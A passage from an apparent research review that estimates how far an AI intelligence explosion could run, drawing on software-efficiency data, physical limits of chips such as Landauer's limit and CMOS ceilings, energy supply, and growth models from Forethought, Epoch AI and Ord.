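Davidson and Houlden note that gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would be much larger than any researchers have observed. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, but found no clear example of a much larger gain over any period.

One reader pointed out that this history shows how much less computation developers need to reach a fixed level of ability, and those reductions must end once the task needs only its minimum amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden instead ask how much better a system could become with the same computation, where there may be more room for improvement. Davidson agreed that this weakened the comparison with history. He knew of no data on how much computation the methods of GPT-2's time would have needed to match the best model that developers can train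 today with the same computing budget.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares published estimates of the rate of progress. They come from two papers he wrote with different colleagues, one by Aaron Scher, and one by Parker Whitfill and two co-authors. The table adds Ho's own best guess and the two lower figures from Gundlach and colleagues and from Patel and Han. The last column shows how long a gain of 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, would take at each rate.

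| Source | Gain per year | Range | Years for 11 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2026 | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 | 56 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2.1 times | Not given | 34 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 23 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2–40 | 23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2–50 | 14 |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 2–50 | 11 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2–200 | 8 |

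Davidson and Houlden treat each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress because effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. Some of that growth came from adding chips, so each order of magnitude represents more than one year of software progress, unless software alone improves as fast as Ho guesses.

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. A common method is to find models with similar benchmark scores and measure how quickly the computation used to train them falls. Companies often keep the amount of computation secret, and a few unusual models can distort the trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extending that fivefold monthly drop over a full year would give an efficiency gain of more than 200 million times.

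Other studies fit a statistical model to all the data at once, but some assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made one of Ho's estimates as much as nine times too high. Most of the estimates also leave out much of the training that comes after text prediction, though this later training has driven a large part of recent progress. Ho says his own figure might change from day to day.

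High rates of improvement are also hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of ten times a year would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho does not think their designs differ nearly enough to explain such a gain, and suggests that better data played a large part.

One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training computation. Distillation still requires training the larger model first. It greatly reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities, so a high measured rate of progress may partly reflect copying and give little indication of how far the best models could improve.

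The gains from selecting better data may not continue either. Patel and Han point out that most of the datasets they tested were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and that choosing more carefully from a fixed archive can only help so much. They also suspect that careful selection helps small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from almost everything.

### Gains that depend on scale

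Ho's other explanation is that some improvements become more valuable as models grow. The strongest evidence for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues. An earlier estimate was that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements on small models and could account for a gain of less than 10 times.

They then trained models of several sizes using two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, which replaced it and is now used in nearly all language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of what a typical notable model used in 2023. At that scale, an early form of the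 transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

The other improvement that grew with scale was the Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data, which raised efficiency by a further factor of 3.7. With smaller changes included, efficiency rose by a factor of 3,360 over the period, still less than the earlier estimate. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

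These totals are extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the 2023 figure. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's results.

If they are right, past progress is a poor guide to what software could achieve on fixed hardware, because much of it came from running a few good designs on ever more chips. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for this by assuming that research will be less productive once hardware stops growing. This dependence on more chips does not change the theoretical limit of software, but it could make the practical limit much lower.

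An AI company with 10^28 FLOP to spend on training could benefit from designs that look unimpressive in small tests. To find them, its AI researchers might have to run many very large experiments, which would compete for the same chips.

### What an order of magnitude of efficiency is worth

Gundlach and colleagues found that the rate of efficiency progress can depend entirely on the model used for comparison. They considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient modification. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes about 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary transformers of the same size, every model in the series is twice as efficient, so there is no improvement from year to year.

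The number of OOMs can also be a misleading measure of how much performance has improved. In an invented example, the failure rate after training with computation C is C^(−0.1) for an old method and C^(−0.15) for a new one.

| Computation used | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Computation the old method would need to match the new one | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10% | 3.2% | 10^15 | 5 OOMs |
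| 10^20 | 1% | 0.1% | 10^30 | 10 OOMs |

With the larger budget, the new method is ten billion times more efficient than the old one, but it raises the success rate only from 99% to 99.9%. If the old method could never get above a 99% success rate, even a small improvement would count as an infinite gain in efficiency.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates what each order of magnitude of effective compute would mean in practice. In one version, a gain of 6 orders of magnitude would yield the equivalent of 20 million AI workers, each thinking at 200 times human speed. In a typical research field, each would be about as good as the best person in a population a million times larger than the real one. According to the article, this ranking is too cautious for abilities far beyond the human range, and standard deviations above the average professional are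 a better measure. Both measures assume that there is still room to do the work better.

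## Chips, energy and the physics of computing

Effective compute also grows when people build better chips, or more of them. Energy limits both, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. The amount of computation the world can do in a year is the number of operations its chips perform per joule, multiplied by the number of joules people can supply to them. (A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second.)

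### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer has to give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit of information it erases. To see why, imagine a box with a wall across the middle and a single gas molecule inside. The molecule's position stores a bit, with left for 0 and right for 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. A machine can do this by removing the wall and slowly pushing in a piston from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. The molecule pushes back with an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and V is the volume the molecule can still move in. Halving the volume therefore takes work of

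W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2.

The molecule is no hotter at the end, so all of this work has become heat in the surroundings. A better-designed machine could not avoid releasing this heat, because erasure halves the number of places where the molecule might be. This lowers the molecule's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

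At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Running the chip colder lowers the energy needed per erasure, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat into a warmer room, and even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the colder chip saves.

Forethought uses Landauer's limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and Forethought allows about two more for intermediate steps. At the limit, a chip erasing 10 bits per operation could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10^13, so the limit is 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

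No ordinary computer is likely to get that close. The piston reaches the minimum only if it moves infinitely slowly, and *Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations* (2025) shows more generally that faster and more accurate operations must give off more heat. Ten erasures per operation is also very few, since a real circuit switches many transistors to multiply two numbers.

### How far present chip technology could go

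Nearly all of today's chips use a technology called CMOS, which represents 0s and 1s by electric charge. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient CMOS could become, starting from the energy that present chips use. The table compares some of their figures with Landauer's minimum.

| Action | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
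|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at Landauer's limit | 2.9 × 10^−21 | 1 |
| One 16-bit operation | 1.5 × 10^−13 | 50 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10^−13 | 200 million |
| Fetching a bit from memory | 5 × 10^−12 | 1.7 billion |

Moving data costs more than calculating with it. Fetching a single bit from memory takes as much energy as about 33 operations.

Ho and colleagues split the energy of an operation into two parts:

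E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

The first part is the energy Q needed to switch a transistor, multiplied by the number N of transistors that switch. A transistor that stores a bit reliably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, and even a very simple 4-bit multiplier switches about 30 transistors. The second part is the energy needed to charge the wires. C is the capacitance per metre (the charge a metre of wire holds per volt), L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues assumed one wire for each transistor that switches. They also considered the current that leaks through idle transistors, but found that it would probably be negligible.

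Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the wires' capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage could save much more energy. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy used by the wires by a factor of 36. At still lower voltages, a transistor that is off lets through nearly as much current as one that is on, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings.

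Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and drew values at random to estimate the ceiling. Their central estimate is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, performs about 1.4 × 10^12, so CMOS could improve about 200-fold (2.3 orders of magnitude), with a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold. This is a practical limit for CMOS only, and excludes alternatives such as chips that compute with light or analogue signals, or that calculate inside memory.

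The H100 performs about 3 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, twice its 16-bit rate. Forethought's starting figure of 10^13 was therefore about three times too high, and the gap to its Landauer-based limit was closer to 7 OOMs. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. About 2 of the 7 OOMs are within reach of present technology, and the rest would need a different kind of chip.

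The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years and bring chips to the CMOS ceiling in the late 2030s. AI that designed chips could get them there sooner, but without raising the ceiling. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) also expected hardware to improve by no more than about 2 orders of magnitude within 15 years, partly because they saw no real successor to the transistor.

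### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure. Adding 2 and 2 gives 4, but so does adding 1 and 3, so a computer that keeps only the answer has lost information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. Landauer thought this extra information would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett proposed a solution. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to restore the rest of its memory to its starting state. This takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).

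Reversible computing takes much longer still when memory is short, because the computer must clear some intermediate results by running backwards and recompute them later. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, calculate when this saves energy. Suppose the computer has room for eight saved states. Without erasing anything, it can complete a calculation of at most 128 steps, which takes 2,187 moves using Bennett's method. Each move computes a saved state or reverses that computation. A computer that erased each old state as it went would need only 128 moves and 127 erasures. Bennett's method therefore saves energy only if one erasure uses more energy than about 16 moves.

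The plan that uses the least energy for a long calculation often combines reversible steps with erasures. If an erasure takes 50 times as much energy as a move, the computer should run 22 steps reversibly, erase one saved state and repeat. It should erase every time if an erasure takes no more energy than a move.

A computer can use very little energy per operation if it works slowly. Ordinary chips change their voltages abruptly, which turns the energy into heat, whereas a reversible chip changes them gradually and recovers part of the energy. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, the energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed. A chip running at a tenth of the speed would use about a tenth of the energy per operation, but it would take ten of them to do the work of one fast chip.

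At recent prices, running more chips at lower speeds costs far more than it saves in electricity. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Replacing it with ten equally expensive chips, each running at a tenth of the speed, would save $2,700 in electricity but add $270,000 to the purchase price. The trade would make more sense if chips became very cheap, or if a company had plenty of chips but could not get enough power. Slower chips also run cooler, so they can sit closer together, which saves space and shortens the distance data has to travel.

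Reversible computing hardware is at an early stage. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That saving is about 0.15 orders of magnitude. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a built-in power supply that recycles energy. Its logic consisted only of simple circuits such as adders, as eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* reports. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and nobody has shown that the savings would hold at that size.

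Superconducting circuits might get closer to Landauer's limit. Herr (2025), in *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic*, modelled one type and found that the devices on a chip could dissipate about seven times the limit. But these circuits work only a few degrees above absolute zero, and real refrigerators are much less efficient than ideal ones, so total energy use, including cooling, would be much higher.

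Physics would still limit the speed of a computer that erased nothing. In 2000 the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, roughly 35 orders of magnitude more than an H100. To reach that rate, the computer would have to convert its entire mass into energy and keep control of it at around a billion degrees. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, so Lloyd's limit isn't useful for predicting the performance of future chips.

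### How much energy chips could use

The energy supply would allow far larger training runs even with present technology. If CMOS chips reached their limit of energy efficiency and a single training run used as much energy as the world did in 2021, it could perform about 10^35 operations in a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

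Forethought uses the energy available to run chips to estimate how far their number could grow. It assumed in March 2025 that data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10–20% of this, or 0.1–0.3% of the total. It suggests that AI's share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two increases gives a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

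The starting figure for data centres was reasonable. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI's share is harder to establish because companies rarely publish it, but it has grown quickly since. Suppose AI now uses 1% of all electricity, several times Forethought's figure. Growth to the same end point of 10–30% would then be a factor of 10 to 30 instead of 100, which takes between half an OOM and one OOM off the estimate because some of the growth would already have happened.

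Forethought's solar figure looks too high. The world uses about 18 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is more than half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, including the oceans. In *The AI industrial explosion*, Damon Binder calculates that covering all land with solar panels, which nobody would want to do, would supply about 6,000 terawatts. That is some 330 times present use, or about a tenth of Forethought's figure.

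Materials would also run short. Binder's design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, although engineers could extract iodine from seawater and might do without caesium. Covering all land would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, over three times the world's estimated resources.

Energy supply could nevertheless grow quickly. An economy powered by solar panels cannot double in much less time than a panel takes to produce the energy used to make it, which is about a year for today's panels. Binder designs thinner panels that would do this in days, though they would last only a year. Assuming abundant robot labour, and counting the factories and the time to build them, he finds that the energy supply could double every few weeks. He thinks that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could limit growth more. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025)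 note in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that building a new chip factory takes years, though they expect AI to shorten such delays.

Forethought adds about 9 orders of magnitude to the theoretical limit for collecting the sun's entire output in space, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. The practical limit depends on whether anyone could surround the sun with collectors and run computers on the power, which is far beyond present engineering.

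### Forethought's combined totals

To get its totals, Forethought adds the orders of magnitude for chip efficiency and chip production to its midpoint of about 12 for software.

| What improves | Total gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 12 OOMs |
| Software and chip technology | 18 OOMs |
| Software, chip technology and chip production with energy from Earth | 23 OOMs |
| The same, with all the sun's energy | 32 OOMs |

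These totals measure effective compute, not performance. Forethought calls its work a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. It also sets aside human constraints such as regulation and warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

The software estimate is based on a training run of 10^29 FLOP for a hypothetical "GPT-6", not the GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI later released. Forethought got this figure by assuming that training compute would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. These numbers are rough. The companion paper by Davidson and colleagues gives the room for software improvement as 13 orders of magnitude in its summary and 12 in its main text, a tenfold difference.

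More cautious assumptions about hardware give a much smaller total. If chips stopped at the CMOS ceiling, they would add about 2 OOMs instead of 6. If AI already used 1% of the world's electricity and solar power could grow only 330-fold, chip production would add about 4 OOMs instead of 5. With Forethought's 12 OOMs for software, the total using energy from Earth would be about 18 OOMs instead of 23, and two thirds of it would come from the software estimate, which is largely guesswork.

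## How far an intelligence explosion would run before it levelled off

Forethought's totals measure how far AI could improve before reaching a limit, but an intelligence explosion could slow down long before that point. How far it went would depend on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system does all of a company's software research and writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI systems. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. The table extends their two examples to a fourth doubling.

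| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed if the number triples each time | Months taken | Papers needed if the number rises by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers needed for a doubling triples each time, every doubling takes longer than the last and progress keeps slowing. If it rises by only half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. The dividing line is an exact doubling in the number of papers, where every doubling takes the same time because the workforce also doubles.

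The *returns to software research*, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 when progress fizzles out and 1.7 when it explodes.

Most growth models of self-improvement use an equation of the form

dS/dt = kS^m,

where S is the level of software, k is a constant and m is the strength of the feedback. If m is 1, software grows by a fixed percentage each year. If m is below 1, that percentage falls over time. If m is above 1, it rises, and software would become infinite by a certain date. In the version that Davidson and Tom Houlden use, m = 1 + β(r − 1), so m is above 1 exactly when r is. (Ord uses the letter r for m itself, so his r is a different quantity.)

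Davidson and Houlden calculate r as αλ/β, where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and α is the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than from computing power for experiments. Their median values are β = 0.25, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, which give r = 1.2 and m = 1.05. At these values, each doubling of software speeds up progress by only about 3.5%.

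### Adding a limit to the model

Software cannot improve without limit, so Davidson and Houlden make r fall by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the effective limits, where further research achieves nothing. In their median case, r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 OOMs away. r therefore falls by 0.109 per OOM and drops below 1 after about 1.8 OOMs, a sixth of the way to the limit. Acceleration ends at that point, which fits their statement that progress starts to slow after "a few OOMs".

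Their simulation begins when AI has replaced every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In the median case, this immediately makes software progress eight times as fast as in recent years. They assume that software had been doubling every three months and had contributed half of overall AI progress, with growing computing power contributing the other half. With every input at its median, the equations give approximately this path:

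| Time since full automation | Software gain | Pace of software progress compared with recent years |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 OOMs | 8 times |
| 5 months | 1.8 OOMs | 10.5 times |
| 1 year | 4.4 OOMs | 5 times |
| 2½ years | 6 OOMs | The same |

Most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump, when AI takes over the research. The feedback that follows adds only about 30% to the pace at its peak. After two and a half years, software is improving no faster than it did under human researchers, although it is still five orders of magnitude from its limit. The practical limit could therefore be well below the effective limit.

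Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. They put the chance of more than three years of overall AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. They describe their own model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

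### How much the assumed limit matters

If the limit is further away, software progress accelerates for longer and levels off higher, but the starting value of r matters at least as much. The table shows how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) software improves by before acceleration ends, assuming r falls according to Davidson and Houlden's rule.

| Starting value of r | Limit 6 OOMs away | Limit 11 OOMs away | Limit 16 OOMs away |
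|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

Davidson and Houlden think ten years of AI progress in one year would require the limit on software efficiency to be more than 10 orders of magnitude away, and returns to stay favourable until software is close to that limit. Thirty years of progress in one year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, or a new kind of AI that improves greatly without much more effective compute.

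They also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually. Because this version starts earlier, they raised the distance to the limit to between 9 and 19 OOMs and the median r to 1.7. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The limit seems to matter most for the extreme outcomes, although r rose at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

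Nobody knows whether r would fall steadily. Davidson and Houlden accept that it could drop much sooner, or stay near its starting value until software is within one OOM of the limit. The timing of the drop greatly affects how fast software improves. If r stayed at 1.2 for the first 10 of the 11 OOMs, the median case would cover those 10 OOMs in about ten months, by which time software progress would be 16 times as fast as at the start.

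The starting value of 1.2 is uncertain too. It comes from Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.4 for image recognition, which compares gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raise this to about 4, because better training also produces more capable models and because developers keep improving models after the initial training. They then reduce it in three steps:

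- to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing
- to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever larger computers to design algorithms for
- to 1.2, because earlier research would have used up some of the easier improvements.

If the result were only a sixth lower, progress would not accelerate. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software are inconclusive, ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

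Progress could still be fast for a while with r below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software improves 32-fold in ten months.

### Reasons to place the limit far away

Eth and Davidson see no good reason why the limit would be only slightly above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Like Bostrom, they argue from evolution that humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent species possible. They add that cognitive ability varies widely between people, and that humanity still gains from a growing population, more specialisation and new culture. They also point to the gap between the computation used to train AI and the computation a person uses while growing up.

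These arguments support different kinds of room for improvement. The comparison with a person's upbringing suggests that AI could learn more efficiently, but not that it could do better work once trained. Gains from population and specialisation show what larger groups can achieve, and a company could get some of those gains by running more copies of the same AI. Only the arguments from evolution and from differences between people suggest that a single system could think much better than a person, and neither shows how much better.

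Where the limit lies also affects whether an explosion starts. If r falls as software approaches its limit, a nearby limit could bring r below 1 before AI can take over the research. Eth and Davidson therefore think a software intelligence explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, while more of the possible improvements remain.

### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

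AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI objected that a larger AI workforce sharing a fixed number of chips might soon have too few experiments to learn from. It pointed to an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If thinking and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research, Epoch AI argued, a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

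Davidson examines the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives thinking and computing power equal weight and holds computing power fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, then even unlimited thinking could speed up software progress by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
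|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, published later the same year, uses an elasticity of 1, so it has no hard bottleneck of this kind. Davidson had already judged that 1 was probably a little too high and that the true figure was most likely above 0.83. He notes that the economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while an explosion would change the ratio of thinking to computing power by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

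Davidson's most direct reply is that experiments need less compute as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which also keep growing. Davidson responds that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet progress has not slowed.

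That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of researchers and the computing power for smaller experiments were both growing. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the most valuable improvements help mainly at large scale, which counts against relying on small experiments.

Davidson concludes that a bottleneck would probably make little difference until AI had increased the amount of thinking by several orders of magnitude. But under his formula, the effect is already sizeable at three orders of magnitude if the elasticity is 0.83. A thousand times as much thinking would then make progress about 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times at an elasticity of 1. He estimates a 10–40% chance that software improves by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

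The greatest possible speed-up also depends on the weight given to computing power. At an elasticity of 0.83, raising that weight from a half to two thirds lowers the limit from 32 times to about 8. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a weight of about two thirds with an elasticity of 1. This cuts the returns to thinking to about a third of what they would otherwise be, below the level needed for acceleration. The post recommends experiments to settle the question, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

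Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They compared computing power per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 with the price of computing relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that if wages double relative to the price of computing, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee. At that elasticity, thinking and computing power would be easy to substitute for each other, and an explosion would be possible.

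They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. The results differ because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

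Neither estimate is reliable. Each uses only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption effectively holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

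### How short each cycle could become

An explosion also takes time because each round of improvement takes time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that capability can become infinite by a certain date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Larger improvements in each round are not enough alone, because only a finite number of rounds would fit before that date.

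Ray Solomonoff described the extreme case in 1985. If AI researchers took two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. An infinite number of doublings would then fit into four years. But if no doubling could take less than three months, the first four would take 45 months, and after that the computers would become 16 times as fast each year, a growth rate that is extremely rapid but constant.

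Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Some rounds take seconds, as when an AI rewrites the program that feeds it instructions and tools, but these change only a small part of the system. Better training methods take months, and replacing today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut each run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute.

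When Davidson and Houlden added retraining time to their simulation, their results barely changed. But they assumed that training could keep getting shorter as progress sped up, which Ord doubts. A minimum training time matters most in the fastest scenarios. In the median case, the pace rises only about 30% after the initial jump, so training runs would need to shorten by only about a quarter.

Ord separately lists six limits on how high capability could go:

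- Even an ideal reasoner would still need experiments and could not predict everything.
- Resources are finite, and the solar system has only one star.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than other software could be with the same computing power.
- Training data may lack important information, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words.
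- The AI that begins the process may have weaknesses that stop it earlier.

Only the limits on an ideal reasoner apply to every possible system. The rest are practical, and new hardware, methods or data could raise some of them. Davidson and Houlden's effective limits cover less than Ord's list because they apply only to software on fixed hardware. Explosions that began with different AI systems might also end at different levels.

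Combining a minimum generation time with a limit on capability gives the four phases that Ord considers plausible:

| Phase | What happens | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential |
| 1 | AI does more of the research and rounds get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | Rounds stop getting shorter but still bring the same percentage gain | Exponential, at a much higher rate |
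| 3 | Capability approaches a limit | Slows down and levels off |

Phase 2 lasts only as long as each round brings the same percentage gain. Davidson and Houlden's median case has no such steady period, because returns fall from the start and the pace begins to drop after about five months. Ord does not estimate how long any phase would last or how high capability would go. He notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

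### What a million-fold gain would buy

In the median case, software gains its first six orders of magnitude (a million-fold improvement) in about two and a half years. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain in effective compute might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

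If an intelligence explosion started with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, it would end up with 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed, or a year of human thought every three days. The gap between one of these final AI researchers and a top human expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

The increases in number and speed together provide 4,000 times as much thinking, and the rest of the gain goes into better thinking. How much this improves results depends on the task. In the invented example below, two tasks start with the same error rate, and every million-fold gain in effective compute cuts the avoidable error to a quarter of its previous level. All the error is avoidable on the first task, but 8 percentage points of it are unavoidable on the second.

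| Effective compute | Error if all of it is avoidable | Error if 8 points are irreducible |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 10% | 10% |
| A million times more | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| A trillion times more | 0.6% | 8.1% |

On the task with irreducible error, the first million-fold gain brings most of the possible improvement and the second adds almost nothing. Many real tasks have similar limits. Thirty million researchers could not win at checkers against an opponent who makes no mistakes, or speed up animal studies that have to be done one after another. They might find a better way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices, but could not go below the proven lower bound.

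The estimate of how capable each researcher would be also assumes that a system could be three times as far ahead of a top expert as that expert is ahead of a median one. A system with that lead could make far better discoveries in a field where people miss most of the good ideas, but the lead is impossible in a field where top experts are already close to the limit.

In this model, AI research is itself a task with a limit. At the effective limits, r is zero, so the 30 million researchers could not make software on that hardware any more efficient. They could still work on chips, medicine or mathematics, where progress has other limits.

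### Whether self-improvement is accelerating yet

AI already helps to improve AI, but an intelligence explosion requires this feedback to be strong enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) estimated how close the feedback was to that threshold. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks.

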